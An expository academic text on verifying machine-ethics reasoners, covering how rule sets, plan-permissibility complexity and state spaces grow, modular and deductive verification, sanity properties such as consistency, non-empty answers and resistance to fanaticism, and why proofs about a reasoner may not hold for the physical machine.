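The smart home that would not evacuate had two actions and only a handful of causal rules, yet the specialists who built it overlooked the fault. A care robot or an aircraft would need far more rules. As an encoding grows, people have more to read, the reasoner has more to compute, and a verifier has more situations to search. These three kinds of work grow at different rates, and reducing one may not reduce the others.

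### What a person has to read

A list of $n$ rules contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could interact, so 50 rules make 1,225 pairs and 500 rules make 124,750, about a hundred times as many. A reader who spent one minute on each pair would need about 20 hours to check the 50 rules and about a year of full-time work to check the 500. The rules in most pairs would not affect each other, but the reader would have to check every pair to find the ones that do.

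Some faults arise only when three or more rules combine. One reason for the smart home's refusal depended on the small penalty for having the lights on, the causal chain from light to safety, and the ban on bad means. Removing any one of the three removes this reason. Fifty rules contain 19,600 groups of three. Dennis and colleagues require a pairwise check in Juno. If two contexts, such as night and fire, can hold at the same time, they must not give the same outcome different utilities. This rules out direct contradictions, but the smart home's refusal didn't involve one.

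Few researchers have tested how well people foresee what a set of formal rules allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers in which researchers claimed that people can interpret rules written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds at which times. None of those researchers had tested the rules on anyone but themselves. Siu, Leahy and Mann then asked 62 people to check rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plan could obey them and lose, or no plan could obey them.

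On average, the participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the rule sets were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants tended to approve rule sets. They were usually right about the valid ones, but wrong more than half the time about those that allowed a losing plan. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Stakeholder sign-off relies on the same kind of judgement, so it may be least reliable when the rules permit something bad.

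Siu and colleagues used rule sets of 17 to 49 symbols and found no significant effect of length on accuracy. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference either. Perhaps even the short sets were so hard that people could not do much worse on the longer ones. The result is not evidence that people would handle 500 rules as well as five.

Training may not help much. In a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants learn actively, with or without feedback on their answers. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between these participants and those who did no active learning.

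These experiments are about robot movements, whereas ethical rules use more familiar words, such as "harm" and "privacy". Familiar words may make rules easier to read, but they can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies of computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language. When a specification referred to real-world objects or situations, the computer scientists tended to reason about them informally instead of following the logic.

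An engineer can show people only the facts that settled a decision instead of the full set of rules. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) does this for HERA, the library of ethical reasoners inside Juno. In the paper's example, a trolley will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill another. A do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes a bad consequence, so it permits the bystander to do nothing. The full formula behind this verdict has eight parts, two for each person's death and two for each person's survival. In each pair, one part covers whether the outcome is bad and the other covers whether doing nothing causes it.

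Their program searches for sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee the verdict, and for necessary reasons, without which the verdict would change. The most concise explanation is a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. For the bystander, the only fact that qualifies is that doing nothing does not cause the first person's death. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) applies similar methods to whole plans, and in one case reduces the objection to a plan to one fact, that lying is bad.

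Such a concise reason does not always exist. If pulling the lever would kill two people, either death is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary for the verdict. The program then has to give a longer explanation or mention only one of the deaths. This will probably happen more often in large encodings, where an action can be wrong for several reasons at once. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining a verdict under double effect already took several minutes on a desktop computer, because the program lists every minimal reason and there can be exponentially many. Even a perfect explanation of one decision would not tell a resident what the program will decide in other cases under the same rules, which she needs to know before she approves them.

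### What the reasoner has to compute

Judging a single action takes fairly little computation. The slowest step that Dennis and colleagues describe in building a HERA model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of actions and consequences, so doubling that number makes the step take about eight times as long. But machines usually carry out plans with many actions, and judging each action separately can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian robot that did this could never accept a temporary loss for the sake of a larger gain later.

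Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, worked out how hard it is to judge a given plan as a whole. Their results use three standard classes of difficulty:

- **Polynomial time:** the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.
- **Co-NP-complete:** a program can quickly confirm a counterexample once it has one, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly or quickly establishes that none exists.
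- **PSPACE-complete:** a program can manage with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases, and most computer scientists think these problems are harder still.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not have prevented any of the harm | Co-NP-complete |
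| Do no instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets five conditions, including the ban on harmful means | Co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No better outcome is reachable | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have prevented any of the harm | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a plan against deontology is easy because the program only has to go through the plan once and look up whether each action is bad. For the do-no-harm principle, it may have to work out what would happen if each possible group of actions were skipped. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 such groups, and a plan with 30 has more than a billion.

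The test for harmful means is similar, but the program deletes effects instead of whole actions. Lindner and colleagues explain why it must try different combinations of deletions. Suppose a plan lights a room with both an electric lamp and a candle so that people can see an object. If the program deletes the light from only one source, the object is still visible, so it must also try deleting both. But deleting every occurrence of an effect does not always work. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting the effect of only one changes it.

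This test can close the loophole in which the smart home turns on a second lamp so that neither counts as a cause of safety, but only if the engineer records both lamps as producing the same fact, "the lights are on". If each lamp has its own fact, the program examines them one at a time, and the other lamp still provides enough light, so neither counts as a cause.

Lindner and colleagues prove that judging harm is hard by turning a well-known type of logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. In the plan, performing an action makes a variable true and skipping it leaves the variable false. Skipping actions can prevent the harm only if some choice satisfies all the conditions. A program that could always judge such plans quickly could therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly, which most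 computer scientists believe is impossible.

Checking a plan against utilitarianism is harder because the program has to compare the plan with everything the machine could have achieved instead. Judging a plan therefore requires solving a planning problem. The route to a better outcome may also be far longer than the plan being judged. A puzzle with 30 switches, for example, can require more than a billion moves.

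These results complicate the proposal that a small checker should confirm a proof of every decision, because the checker may struggle to confirm that a harmless plan is allowed. If the do-no-harm principle forbids a plan, the trace can list the actions whose omission would have prevented the harm, and the checker can quickly confirm this. If the principle permits the plan, the trace has to prove that no such group of actions exists, and most computer scientists expect that some of these proofs must be extremely long.

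The complexity classes describe the hardest cases, so a program may still judge many everyday plans quickly. The results also depend on how Lindner and colleagues formalised each theory. Judging a plan by their version of deontology takes little computation because someone has already labelled every action as good, neutral or bad. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) warns that the results do not prove deontology itself more efficient than utilitarianism. Following rules in practice can require knowing every possible situation and recognising which action suits it, and in that case the people who label the actions do much of the work beforehand.

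### What a verifier has to search

Even if each decision is cheap, a verifier that checks every situation may face an enormous number of them. The robot governed by Asimov's laws is a good example. Each of its three laws has three possible results for every pair of tasks. With $k$ tasks there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of cases is

$$3^{\,3k(k-1)/2}$$

Many of these cases make no sense, because one law might rank task 1 above task 2, task 2 above task 3, and task 3 above task 1. Three tasks have only 13 consistent rankings: six without ties, six with one tie, and one in which all three are equal. Four tasks have 75. If each law must give a consistent ranking, the verifier needs only the cube of these numbers:

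| Tasks | All cases | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 2,197 |
| 4 | 387,420,489 | 421,875 |

When Bremner and colleagues added a third task, each proof took more than 4,000 times as long, but the number of cases under the three laws rises by a factor of at most 729. The tie-breaking rule may explain part of the difference, because if it adds a fourth comparison for every pair, the number of cases rises by a factor of 6,561.

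A verifier may leave out the inconsistent cases only if they cannot occur in the real machine, which depends on how the machine decides that two tasks are equal. The robot's usual safety threshold of 1.5 metres always gives a consistent ranking. If an engineer instead treated distances as equal when they differed by less than 10 centimetres, the ranking could be inconsistent. Among tasks that kept the human 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16 metres away, the first would equal the second and the second would equal the third, but the third would be better than the first, so a proof that assumed consistent rankings would not cover this robot.

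Contexts multiply the cases in a similar way. If an encoding depends on $n$ conditions that can each be true or false, there are $2^n$ combinations at every step. Computer scientists call this state explosion. The full smart home model has six conditions: whether it is day or night, whether people are awake, whether there is a fire, whether a parent is watching television, whether a parent is wrapping presents, and whether the children are noisy. These make 64 combinations. Twenty conditions would make more than a million, and thirty more than a billion.

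The conditions can also change from one step to the next, so three steps of the smart home allow 64³ = 262,144 different histories. A model checker does not have to replay them all if it recognises states it has already examined, but this helps less when the machine has memory. Juno can record obligations to act later, and each one that may or may not be pending can double the number of states. Dennis and colleagues published no running times or state counts for their evacuation proofs, so it is hard to tell how many more contexts the method could handle.

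### Smaller searches and shorter rules

Engineers can avoid this growth by training the machine instead of writing rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes this choice as a compromise, because systems that reason with symbols are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems typically scale better. Engineers who want to keep written rules have several ways to make verification more manageable.

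**Abstraction** replaces detailed information with a few categories. The Asimov robot's verifier only needed to represent which task was better, so it did not have to check infinitely many distances. In the search over aircraft plans without content, each plan can violate any combination of the four general principles, which gives 16 possibilities per plan and 4,096 for three plans, however many roads and fields the real landscape contains. But with ten principles, three plans would give more than a billion combinations.

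The aircraft team also varied the availability of plans in one search and their success in another, which Dennis describes as different ways of branching the search space. With four landing sites, each search has at most 16 combinations, so the two together have at most 32, whereas varying both at once could give 256. But separate searches will miss a fault that appears only when one site is unavailable and the plan to land at another fails.

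**Deductive proof** can remove the limit on the number of tasks. Suppose a program goes through a list of tasks and always keeps the better of two. If a model checker has verified the comparison of two tasks, and the rankings are consistent, an engineer can prove the rest by induction. After the first task, the program holds the best task so far, and each further comparison preserves this. The proof covers any number of tasks without a larger search. The engineer still has to prove that the program goes through the whole list, because checking two tasks would not reveal a program that ignores the third.

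A small, separate governor reduces the amount of code that needs an ethical proof. For example, the Hertfordshire home robot described in the workshop report has high-level rules that control its movements, speech and lights. Researchers model-checked its decisions without modelling every motor. They also provided verification support for residents who add their own behaviours, which matters because such a system keeps growing after delivery.

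Dennis and Fisher propose dividing the governor further. Separate "evidential reasoners" would assess features such as safety and privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" would weigh their reports. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the reports. Suppose four evidential reasoners each have 10 yes-or-no conditions. Checking them together could involve $2^{40}$ combinations, or about a trillion, while checking them one at a time involves 4 × 1,024 = 4,096. If each reasoner sends the arbiter one of three possible reports, checking the arbiter adds $3^4$ = 81 more.

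This modular proof works only if the reports contain everything that matters to the decision, which is difficult with double effect. To apply double effect to the smart home, the arbiter would need reports showing that the lights that waste electricity are also the means by which people reach safety. Reports that electricity use is slightly bad and that safety is very good omit this link. If the modules report causal links as well, the arbiter has more combinations to handle, and the modular proof loses much of the work it saved.

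**Defeasible rules** are rules that hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. Dennis lists them as a way to simplify ethical rules, an approach she has explored with Cristina Perea del Olmo. A home robot might have a rule against entering a bedroom without permission, a stronger rule to enter if there is a fire, and a still stronger one to stay out if a firefighter says so. In ordinary logic, each rule must list the conditions of all the stronger rules as exceptions. For 50 rules in a single order of priority, this makes 1,225 exceptions. A defeasible version needs only 49 statements that rank one rule above the next.

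The shorter text is easier to write and correct, but its rules interact in the same ways. A reader may have to check 49 other rules to find out whether the weakest one applies. The verifier must still cover the same number of combinations, because the rules depend on the same conditions.

Solvers can avoid checking the combinations one by one. An engineer writes the question "is there a situation in which the reasoner breaks this property?" as a single formula, and the solver looks for a situation that makes it true. If a robot may never unlock the medicine cabinet for a visitor, the solver can rule out all situations with a visitor at once, whatever the time of day and whoever else is at home. The amount of computation depends heavily on the question. Lindner and Möllney's program also used a solver, but to find every minimal reason, whereas a verifier can stop at the first counterexample.

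Solvers can work well on access-control policies, which determine who may read or change which data. Amazon Web Services translates its customers' policies into formulas and uses solvers to check, for example, whether a policy would let a stranger read private files. By 2022 the company was making about a billion solver calls a day. Testing every request separately would be impossible, because the policies can use name patterns that match an unlimited number of requests. But the billion calls mostly reflect a huge number of policies, so they are weak evidence that a solver could handle one enormous ethical encoding.

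Access control also avoids most of what makes ethical reasoning hard. The computer system already has a record of who is logged in and which file they want, whereas somebody has to define harm and consent for an ethical reasoner. Hardly anyone disputes that strangers should not read private files. In Amazon's policies, an explicit prohibition always overrides a permission, and refusing a request is always possible, but the control system of an aircraft without fuel has to choose an option even if its rules prohibit all of them. An access decision also concerns a single request and doesn't require comparing the outcomes of different plans. The success with access control is therefore good evidence for a governor that vetoes single actions under fixed prohibitions, but much weaker evidence for a reasoner that has to judge whole plans by double effect or by their consequences.

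## Which sanity properties can be demanded of every reasoner

A program that controls access to files and one that lands an aircraft share almost no ethical rules, but some requirements might apply to both, such as always returning an answer. If engineers could agree on a list of such sanity properties, they would have part of a specification before they knew the machine's job. The field lacks such common standards. In the 2019 seminar report by Fisher and colleagues, Suzanne Tolmeijer describes a survey in progress and says that half of the papers she selected did not properly evaluate their ethical machines.

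### How the list developed

Dennis's talk at the same seminar covered what can be proved about ethical reasoning systems. In her abstract, she tentatively sorts the properties into three groups: properties of the decision process's implementation, "sanity checking" properties of the ethical encoding, and properties of specific scenarios, where a verifier might also estimate the probabilities of outcomes. Her example of a sanity check was that a house always evacuates its residents in a fire.

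In her 2021 lecture, Dennis listed two kinds of sanity property: safety concerns that override everything else, and legal constraints. By 2024, she and Fisher had moved the fire property to the scenarios and dropped the separate group for sanity checks. In 2025, Dennis added a group called "other formal properties", with one example, fanaticism, in which a moral theory that hardly anyone believes determines the machine's decisions.

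The fire property is a poor candidate for a universal requirement, because residents of a block of flats may be safer behind a closed door if the fire is in the corridor. More general candidates come from logic and from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers in that field already verify voting rules, as *An Introduction to Voting Rule Verification* (Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, 2017) explains. Voting rules resemble ethical reasoners in that nobody can list the right result for every possible input, but people can still require general properties, such as that a voting rule treats all candidates alike.

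### Complete and consistent encodings

An encoding is complete if it gives the reasoner everything it needs in every situation. The printed smart home example is incomplete because it has no rule for danger. Dennis and Fisher also require that no consequence depends on itself. A circular encoding might state that people leave if they are calm and that they are calm if they leave. These rules are consistent with everyone leaving and with nobody leaving, so the reasoner cannot predict which will happen.

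An encoding $e$ is consistent if it never imposes incompatible duties. With $O$ for "the machine is obliged to", this means that for every situation $s$ and every statement $p$,

$$e, s \nvdash O(p) \land O(\neg p)$$

Suppose a hospital robot must give patients every drug on their charts and must never give penicillin to anyone allergic to it. Both rules look sensible, and they conflict only when a doctor writes penicillin on an allergic patient's chart. A solver can find this conflict in advance by searching for a situation in which both rules apply.

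Engineers cannot always remove such conflicts, because the rules may come from the law, the hospital and the patient. They can still require that a conflict about penicillin has no effect on unrelated duties:

$$O(p),\ O(\neg p) \nvdash O(q)$$

Some common deontic logics fail this test. Let $g$ mean that the robot gives the patient penicillin, and $q$ that it locks the ward. The following proof obliges the robot to lock the ward:

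1. $O(g)$. The drug is on the chart.
2. $O(\neg g)$. The patient is allergic.
3. $O(g \land \neg g)$. Two separate duties make one combined duty.
4. $(g \land \neg g) \to q$. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction.
5. $O(q)$. Whoever is obliged to do something is also obliged to do whatever follows from it.

Logicians call this deontic explosion. A proof checker for such a logic would accept every line. Standard deontic logic adds an axiom that duties never conflict, but this does not help. The chart and the allergy then contradict the axiom, so every statement follows, including that the robot must lock the ward.

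An engineer can block the proof in several ways, but each has a drawback. If she gives up the principle behind line 3, a robot that has a duty to fetch a drug and a duty to deliver it may have no duty to do both. If she gives up the principle behind line 5, she also removes the paradox about posting or burning a letter, but a robot that must give a drug before noon may no longer have a duty to give the drug. She can also rank the rules so that the allergy overrides the chart, but then somebody has to rank every pair of rules that might conflict.

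### Answers, better options and names

Other candidates concern the set of permitted actions, $ER(s, e, A)$. The simplest is that the set is never empty:

$$ER(s, e, A) \neq \varnothing$$

The smart home that reasons by double effect fails this test when there is a fire at night.

A reasoner should also never reject an option that is better than all the others in every respect. If $a \succ_i b$ means that $a$ is better than $b$ in respect $i$, the requirement is

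$$\big(\forall b \neq a\ \forall i:\ a \succ_i b\big) \Rightarrow a \in ER(s, e, A)$$

Finally, renaming the options should change nothing except the names in the answer. For any exchange of names $\pi$,

$$ER(\pi s, \pi e, \pi A) = \pi\, ER(s, e, A)$$

A dispatch program that settles ties alphabetically fails this test, because it always sends the ambulance to Adams before Brown when their needs are equal. No program that always returns exactly one option can pass without using chance. If two options are identical except for their names, exchanging the names leaves the situation unchanged, so the program returns the same name when it should return the other one. The reasoner has to return both options and leave the choice to a lottery or a person.

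### A cycle in which no option is best

A reasoner that compares options in pairs may find that each one loses to another. The Asimov robot would have this problem with the hypothetical 10-centimetre threshold, which treats smaller differences in the human's distance from danger as ties. Suppose it has three tasks:

| Task | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from where it was ordered to go |
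|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 m | 3 m |
| B | 1.08 m | 2 m |
| C | 1.00 m | 1 m |

A and B count as equally safe, so the robot's orders determine the ranking, and B is better than A. B and C also count as equally safe, and C is better than B. But A keeps the human 16 centimetres farther from danger than C, so A is better than C. Each task is therefore worse than one of the others, so if the reasoner returns only tasks with no better alternative, it returns nothing.

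For three tasks, Dennis gives the guarantee of an answer as

$$\Diamond\big(\textit{chosen}(t_1) \lor \textit{chosen}(t_2) \lor \textit{chosen}(t_3)\big)$$

and notes that the proof works only if the comparisons are transitive. To see why transitivity is enough, start with any task, move to a better one if there is one, and repeat. If the comparisons are transitive, each new task is better than all the earlier ones. The search therefore never returns to a task it has left, and since the list is finite, it must stop at a task that nothing beats. In the example, the search goes from A to B to C and back to A forever.

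An engineer could avoid the empty answer by having the program go through the list once, comparing each task with the one kept so far and keeping the better of the two. The program would then always choose a task, but with these three it would choose whichever came last, so the robot's behaviour would depend on the arbitrary order of the list.

The choice can also be plainly bad. For example, a fourth task, D, might keep the human 1.12 metres from danger and leave the robot 4 metres from where it was ordered to go. If the program considers the tasks in alphabetical order, B replaces A, C replaces B, and D replaces C because it keeps the human 12 centimetres farther from danger. The robot ends up choosing D, although A is safer for the human and more obedient.

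The rule that ETHAN, the aircraft's agent, uses to compare plans can cause cycles without any measurements, because Dennis and Fisher allow two principles to be equally serious. Suppose that damaging a railway, power lines or a water main are equally serious, and that flying low, breaking a fence or flattening crops are equally minor. Three plans then form a cycle:

- Plan 1 damages the railway and commits all three minor violations.
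- Plan 2 damages the railway and the power lines.
- Plan 3 damages the water main, flies low and breaks a fence.

Plan 1 beats plan 2 because, once the program ignores the railway, only plan 2 has a serious violation. Plan 2 beats plan 3 because their worst violations are equally serious and plan 2 has fewer of them. Plan 3 beats plan 1 for the same reason, which completes a cycle. This cycle does not arise with the four general principles in the 2016 study, because no two of them have the same rank.

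### Limits that hold in every context

The overriding safety concerns and legal constraints on Dennis's 2021 list need special care when an encoding changes with its context. In Juno, the program that runs the smart home, a context consists of a condition and a function $f$ that updates the encoding when the condition is true. Let $N(s)$ be the actions that break a fixed limit in situation $s$. For every combination of contexts that can apply in $s$, with $f$ as their joint update, the requirement is

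$$ER(s, f(e), A) \cap N(s) = \varnothing$$

Suppose a house locks its front door when the children are home alone, and a fire starts. If the context for children treats an unlocked door as very bad, the house may keep them locked in. A model checker can find this case because it tries the two contexts together. Dennis and colleagues designed Juno so that a model checker could verify in this way that every context respects the values that matter most to stakeholders.

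*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) argues that machines need fixed limits, not just adjusted utilities, because people want "hard guarantees" and want to know in advance which actions are forbidden. By contrast, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers absolute rules unlikely to work for machines, just as they do not work for people.

Absolute limits can also conflict with the requirement that the reasoner always return an answer, because every available action may break a limit. The engineer has to either prove that this never happens or, as ETHAN's designers did, allow exceptions.

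### Fanaticism

Some designers do not want to choose one moral theory, so they give the machine several. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies such machines. Each theory gives every action a score. Each theory also has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how widely people accept it. The best-known way to combine theories, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each score by the theory's credence and adds up the results.

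In one example, a firefighting robot is in a smoky hallway and has time to enter only one of two rooms. In the room on the right, it can see one person who has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory, the robot should choose the left room, where it would save two people on average. Under a duty-based theory, it should choose the right room, because it can see somebody there who is about to die.

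| | Utilitarian theory (credence 0.99) | Duty-based theory (credence 0.01) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although almost everyone it serves accepts the theory that implies it should go left. With these scores, it would go left only if credence in the duty-based theory fell below about 1 in 9,000. Many people may think the right room is the better choice anyway, but the objection is that the theory with 99% of the credence had no influence on the decision.

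Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism as a weakness of the method used to combine theories. A method is $k$-fanatical if, for any starting theories and any set of at least two actions, there are theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that, when added, override the original theories' ranking and determine the ranking on their own. (The printed definition omits the requirement of at least two actions, but without it no method could be fanatical.) They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is $k$-fanatical for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5. So is a method that judges each action by the lowest score any theory gives it.

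Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The trimmed mean drops the theories that give an action its lowest and highest scores, up to a total credence of $k$ at each end, and averages the rest. With $k = 0.1$, it drops the duty-based theory and sends the robot left. They prove that it resists fanaticism up to $k$ but not above. The highest median uses the middle score, weighted by credence, and is never fanatical. But if one theory has a credence above 0.5, it ignores all the others, however badly an action scores under them. Szabo and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and expect a trimmed method with a moderate $k$ to be the best compromise.

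But the trimmed mean can reject an option that every theory prefers. With $k = 0.1$ and three theories, this can happen as follows:

| | Theory P (0.80) | Theory Q (0.12) | Theory R (0.08) | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | −100 | −90 | −19.2 |
| Option 2 | −1 | −101 | −1,000 | −14.0 |

All three theories give option 1 the higher score, but the trimmed mean picks option 2. Option 2's lowest score comes from theory R, whose credence is small enough for that score to be dropped. Option 1's lowest score comes from theory Q, whose credence is too large, so none of option 1's scores are dropped. An engineer who adopted the trimmed mean to avoid fanaticism would therefore lose the guarantee that the machine never rejects an option that every theory scores higher than the one it picks. Choosing the option with the highest median keeps this guarantee, as does maximising expected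 choiceworthiness.

### Deriving properties from values

Engineers can also start from a value that nearly everyone shares and work towards something a model checker can test. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, describes a method for this and tries it on a robot that looks after an elderly person at home:

1. Take a general principle, such as "do not harm", and negate it to get "harm".
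2. Ask how harm could come about in this setting, using knowledge of the home and of the robot's goals. The person might lack food or drink, get no medicine or the wrong medicine, go out without supervision, or have an emergency that nobody notices.
3. Keep dividing each answer until it is precise enough to write as a formula. "Not enough food" becomes "fewer than three meals a day", and then "no reminder at mealtimes".
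4. Negate the resulting formulas. These are the properties to check.

One result is that at each mealtime the person is already eating or the robot is about to remind her:

$$\Box\big(\textit{time}(X) \to \textit{eating}(X) \lor \bigcirc\,\textit{remind}(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is a meal and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step".

At every division, the designer must ask whether avoiding all the listed problems would be enough to avoid harm. Winikoff points out that food, drink and medicine do not guarantee health, because people also need exercise and company. No program can check this step, because the statements are still in ordinary English. Winikoff also assumes, for simplicity, that a person always does what the robot reminds her to do. If she ignores the reminders, the robot can satisfy the property about meals while she goes hungry.

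The formula for medicine shows how easily a value can get lost on the way:

$$\Box\big(\textit{issued}(M) \land \textit{prescribed}(M') \to M = M'\big)$$

The property is supposed to mean that the robot issues only what the doctor prescribed. But if a patient needs both insulin and aspirin, a robot that correctly issues insulin violates the property, because insulin is not aspirin. A robot that never issues medicine satisfies it. Winikoff presents the method as an early sketch and asks whether other designers can use it and whether it works for larger systems.

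Ciupa, Belle and Komendantskaya (2025), in *Exploring Verification Frameworks for Social Choice Alignment*, want to verify values that a machine has learned from many people. They propose checking the robustness of neural networks that sort moral preferences into groups. In its usual form, robustness means that a small change to the input $x$ does not change the output:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x')$$

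For example, a car's choice between two groups of pedestrians should not change because a sensor's estimate of someone's height is off by a millimetre. The researchers found in their first results that small perturbations did affect the models, and they suggest alternating between verification and further training.

However, robustness cannot hold everywhere. If a machine's verdict changes at some point as a risk gradually increases, two nearly identical cases on either side of that point must get different verdicts. So the engineer has to choose which cases the verdict should be stable around, and this choice depends on what she considers morally important.

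### Are these properties neutral?

If sanity properties favour some moral theories over others, requiring them of every machine implicitly settles ethical questions. Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a formalism that can be used to test whether a property is neutral between theories. In the report by Fisher and colleagues, Dietrich explains that almost any plausible moral theory can be described by which features of the options matter in each context and how they matter. A property is neutral if it holds under every such description.

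The ban on deontic explosion, in which one conflict between obligations makes every act obligatory, can be demanded of nearly every reasoner. No serious moral theory implies that a conflict about penicillin obliges anyone to lock a ward. The requirement that renaming leave verdicts unchanged is also nearly neutral between moral theories, as long as it applies only to the labels of the options. If it also applied to people, it would rule out theories on which a parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger.

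Requiring an answer is more controversial, because some philosophers believe that a person can face a tragic dilemma in which everything she could do is wrong. An engineer who demands a permitted option in every situation rejects this view. To avoid taking sides, she can instead let the reasoner report that every option is wrong and have a separate rule decide what the machine does next. Transitivity is also disputed. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive when different considerations matter in different comparisons, as they do for the robot with the 10-centimetre threshold. Engineers still have a practical reason to require transitivity, since a machine with cyclic preferences may be unable to justify any choice.

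The requirement about better options depends on which respects count. The lie that gets Mr Smith to exercise may improve everything that he and his family care about, but double effect forbids it. If the list of respects includes only outcomes, double effect violates the requirement. If the list also includes whether the machine deceives anyone, the lie is no longer better in every respect and the conflict disappears. The requirement is neutral only while the list is unspecified, but nobody can test a reasoner against it until someone specifies the list.

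Legal limits are openly ethical commitments. In his position paper with colleagues, Vivek Nallur argues that machines should sometimes break rules. People do this for practical and altruistic reasons, and researchers call it pro-social rule-breaking when the aim is to help somebody affected. Suppose a care robot may not open the medicine cabinet without a nurse, and a patient has an asthma attack while her inhaler is inside. A robot that obeys the limit in every context will leave the cabinet shut.

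An engineer could add an exception for asthma attacks, but Nallur is also concerned about cases where every principle the machine has conflicts with human instincts. He accepts that a machine able to ignore one way of reasoning could ignore them all, and he wants to use stakeholders' preferences to keep it predictable. His proposal is hard to combine with a proof, because a verifier can check that the robot breaks a rule only when a stated condition holds, but that condition is itself a rule with exceptions. It is probably most sensible to verify a few limits that nobody would want a machine to break on its own judgement, such as a ban on killing a patient, and to allow exceptions to lesser rules like the one about the cabinet. ETHAN already does something similar when it breaks the Rules of the Air to avoid a collision.

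Moral particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, have a deeper doubt. They hold that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. Pleasure usually makes an act better, but a bully's pleasure in humiliating somebody makes it worse. If this is true of most features, any fixed list of moral rules will have exceptions that nobody has written down. This most undermines the requirement about better options, which assumes that more of a good feature is always an improvement. Particularists can still accept the ban on explosion and the renaming property, because neither involves a claim about what is good.

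Dennis has some sympathy for a related doubt, observing that ordinary people rarely use philosophical frameworks and still function as moral agents. She hopes to explore reasoning about responsibilities instead. Particularism is less of a problem for machines with narrow jobs. A rule about medicine cabinets may have no universally true version and still give the right answer in nearly every case that one hospital's robot will meet. The engineer must then support the rule with evidence about that hospital, and cannot present it as a requirement on every reasoner.

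### What a reasoner that passes may still do

A very simple reasoner can pass all these tests. Suppose it permits every action that breaks no fixed limit:

$$ER(s, e, A) = A \setminus N(s)$$

This reasoner returns an answer whenever a lawful option exists. It never rejects a lawful option for one that is worse in every respect, and renaming the options does not change its answer. Because it derives no obligations, it cannot reach a conflict between obligations that makes everything obligatory. It also doesn't combine ethical theories, so no theory can dominate the others. A care robot with this reasoner may still leave a lonely patient without company for a week if no limit forbids it.

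A reasoner can rank its options consistently and still rank them backwards. If an engineer reverses a consistent ranking, so that the worst option counts as the best, the comparisons are still transitive, the reasoner still reaches an answer, and names still don't affect it. If she also reverses how options are compared in each respect, the reasoner still never rejects an option that is better in every respect by its own standards. To determine which ranking is the right way round, she needs a requirement about what happens to people, such as a safety limit or a scenario with an agreed answer.

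## Whether a proof about the reasoner holds for the machine that acts

A safety limit such as "keep the child away from the stairs" concerns what happens to a child, but a proof about a reasoner covers only a program's beliefs and choices. The proof can be relied on for the child's safety only if those beliefs are true, the program predicts events well, and the machine runs the same program that the engineer examined.

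### Where errors can enter after the proof

Suppose an engineer has proved that a home robot goes to a toddler whenever it believes she is about to fall down the stairs. She can still fall for any of these reasons:

- The camera misses her because she is behind a chair.
- The camera sees her, but the software that turns measurements into beliefs doesn't produce the right one. It may report danger only when a child is within 1 metre of the stairs, while she is running towards them from 1.2 metres away.
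- The robot simulates what she will do next and wrongly expects her to walk past the stairs.
- The robot runs a different program from the one in the proof, such as Python code of which the engineer verified only a Java translation.

Let each $q$ be the fraction of decisions in which one step goes wrong. The fraction in which at least one step goes wrong is then at most

$$q_{\text{sensing}} + q_{\text{beliefs}} + q_{\text{prediction}} + q_{\text{reasoning}} + q_{\text{execution}}$$

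A proof about the reasoner reduces $q_{\text{reasoning}}$ to 0 and leaves the other terms unchanged. If the camera misses the child one time in 50 and the reasoner makes a mistake one time in 1,000, the proof lowers the sum of these two terms only from 2.1% to 2%. The proof is worth much more if the reasoner's mistakes are concentrated in emergencies, as in the smart home that would not evacuate during a fire at night.

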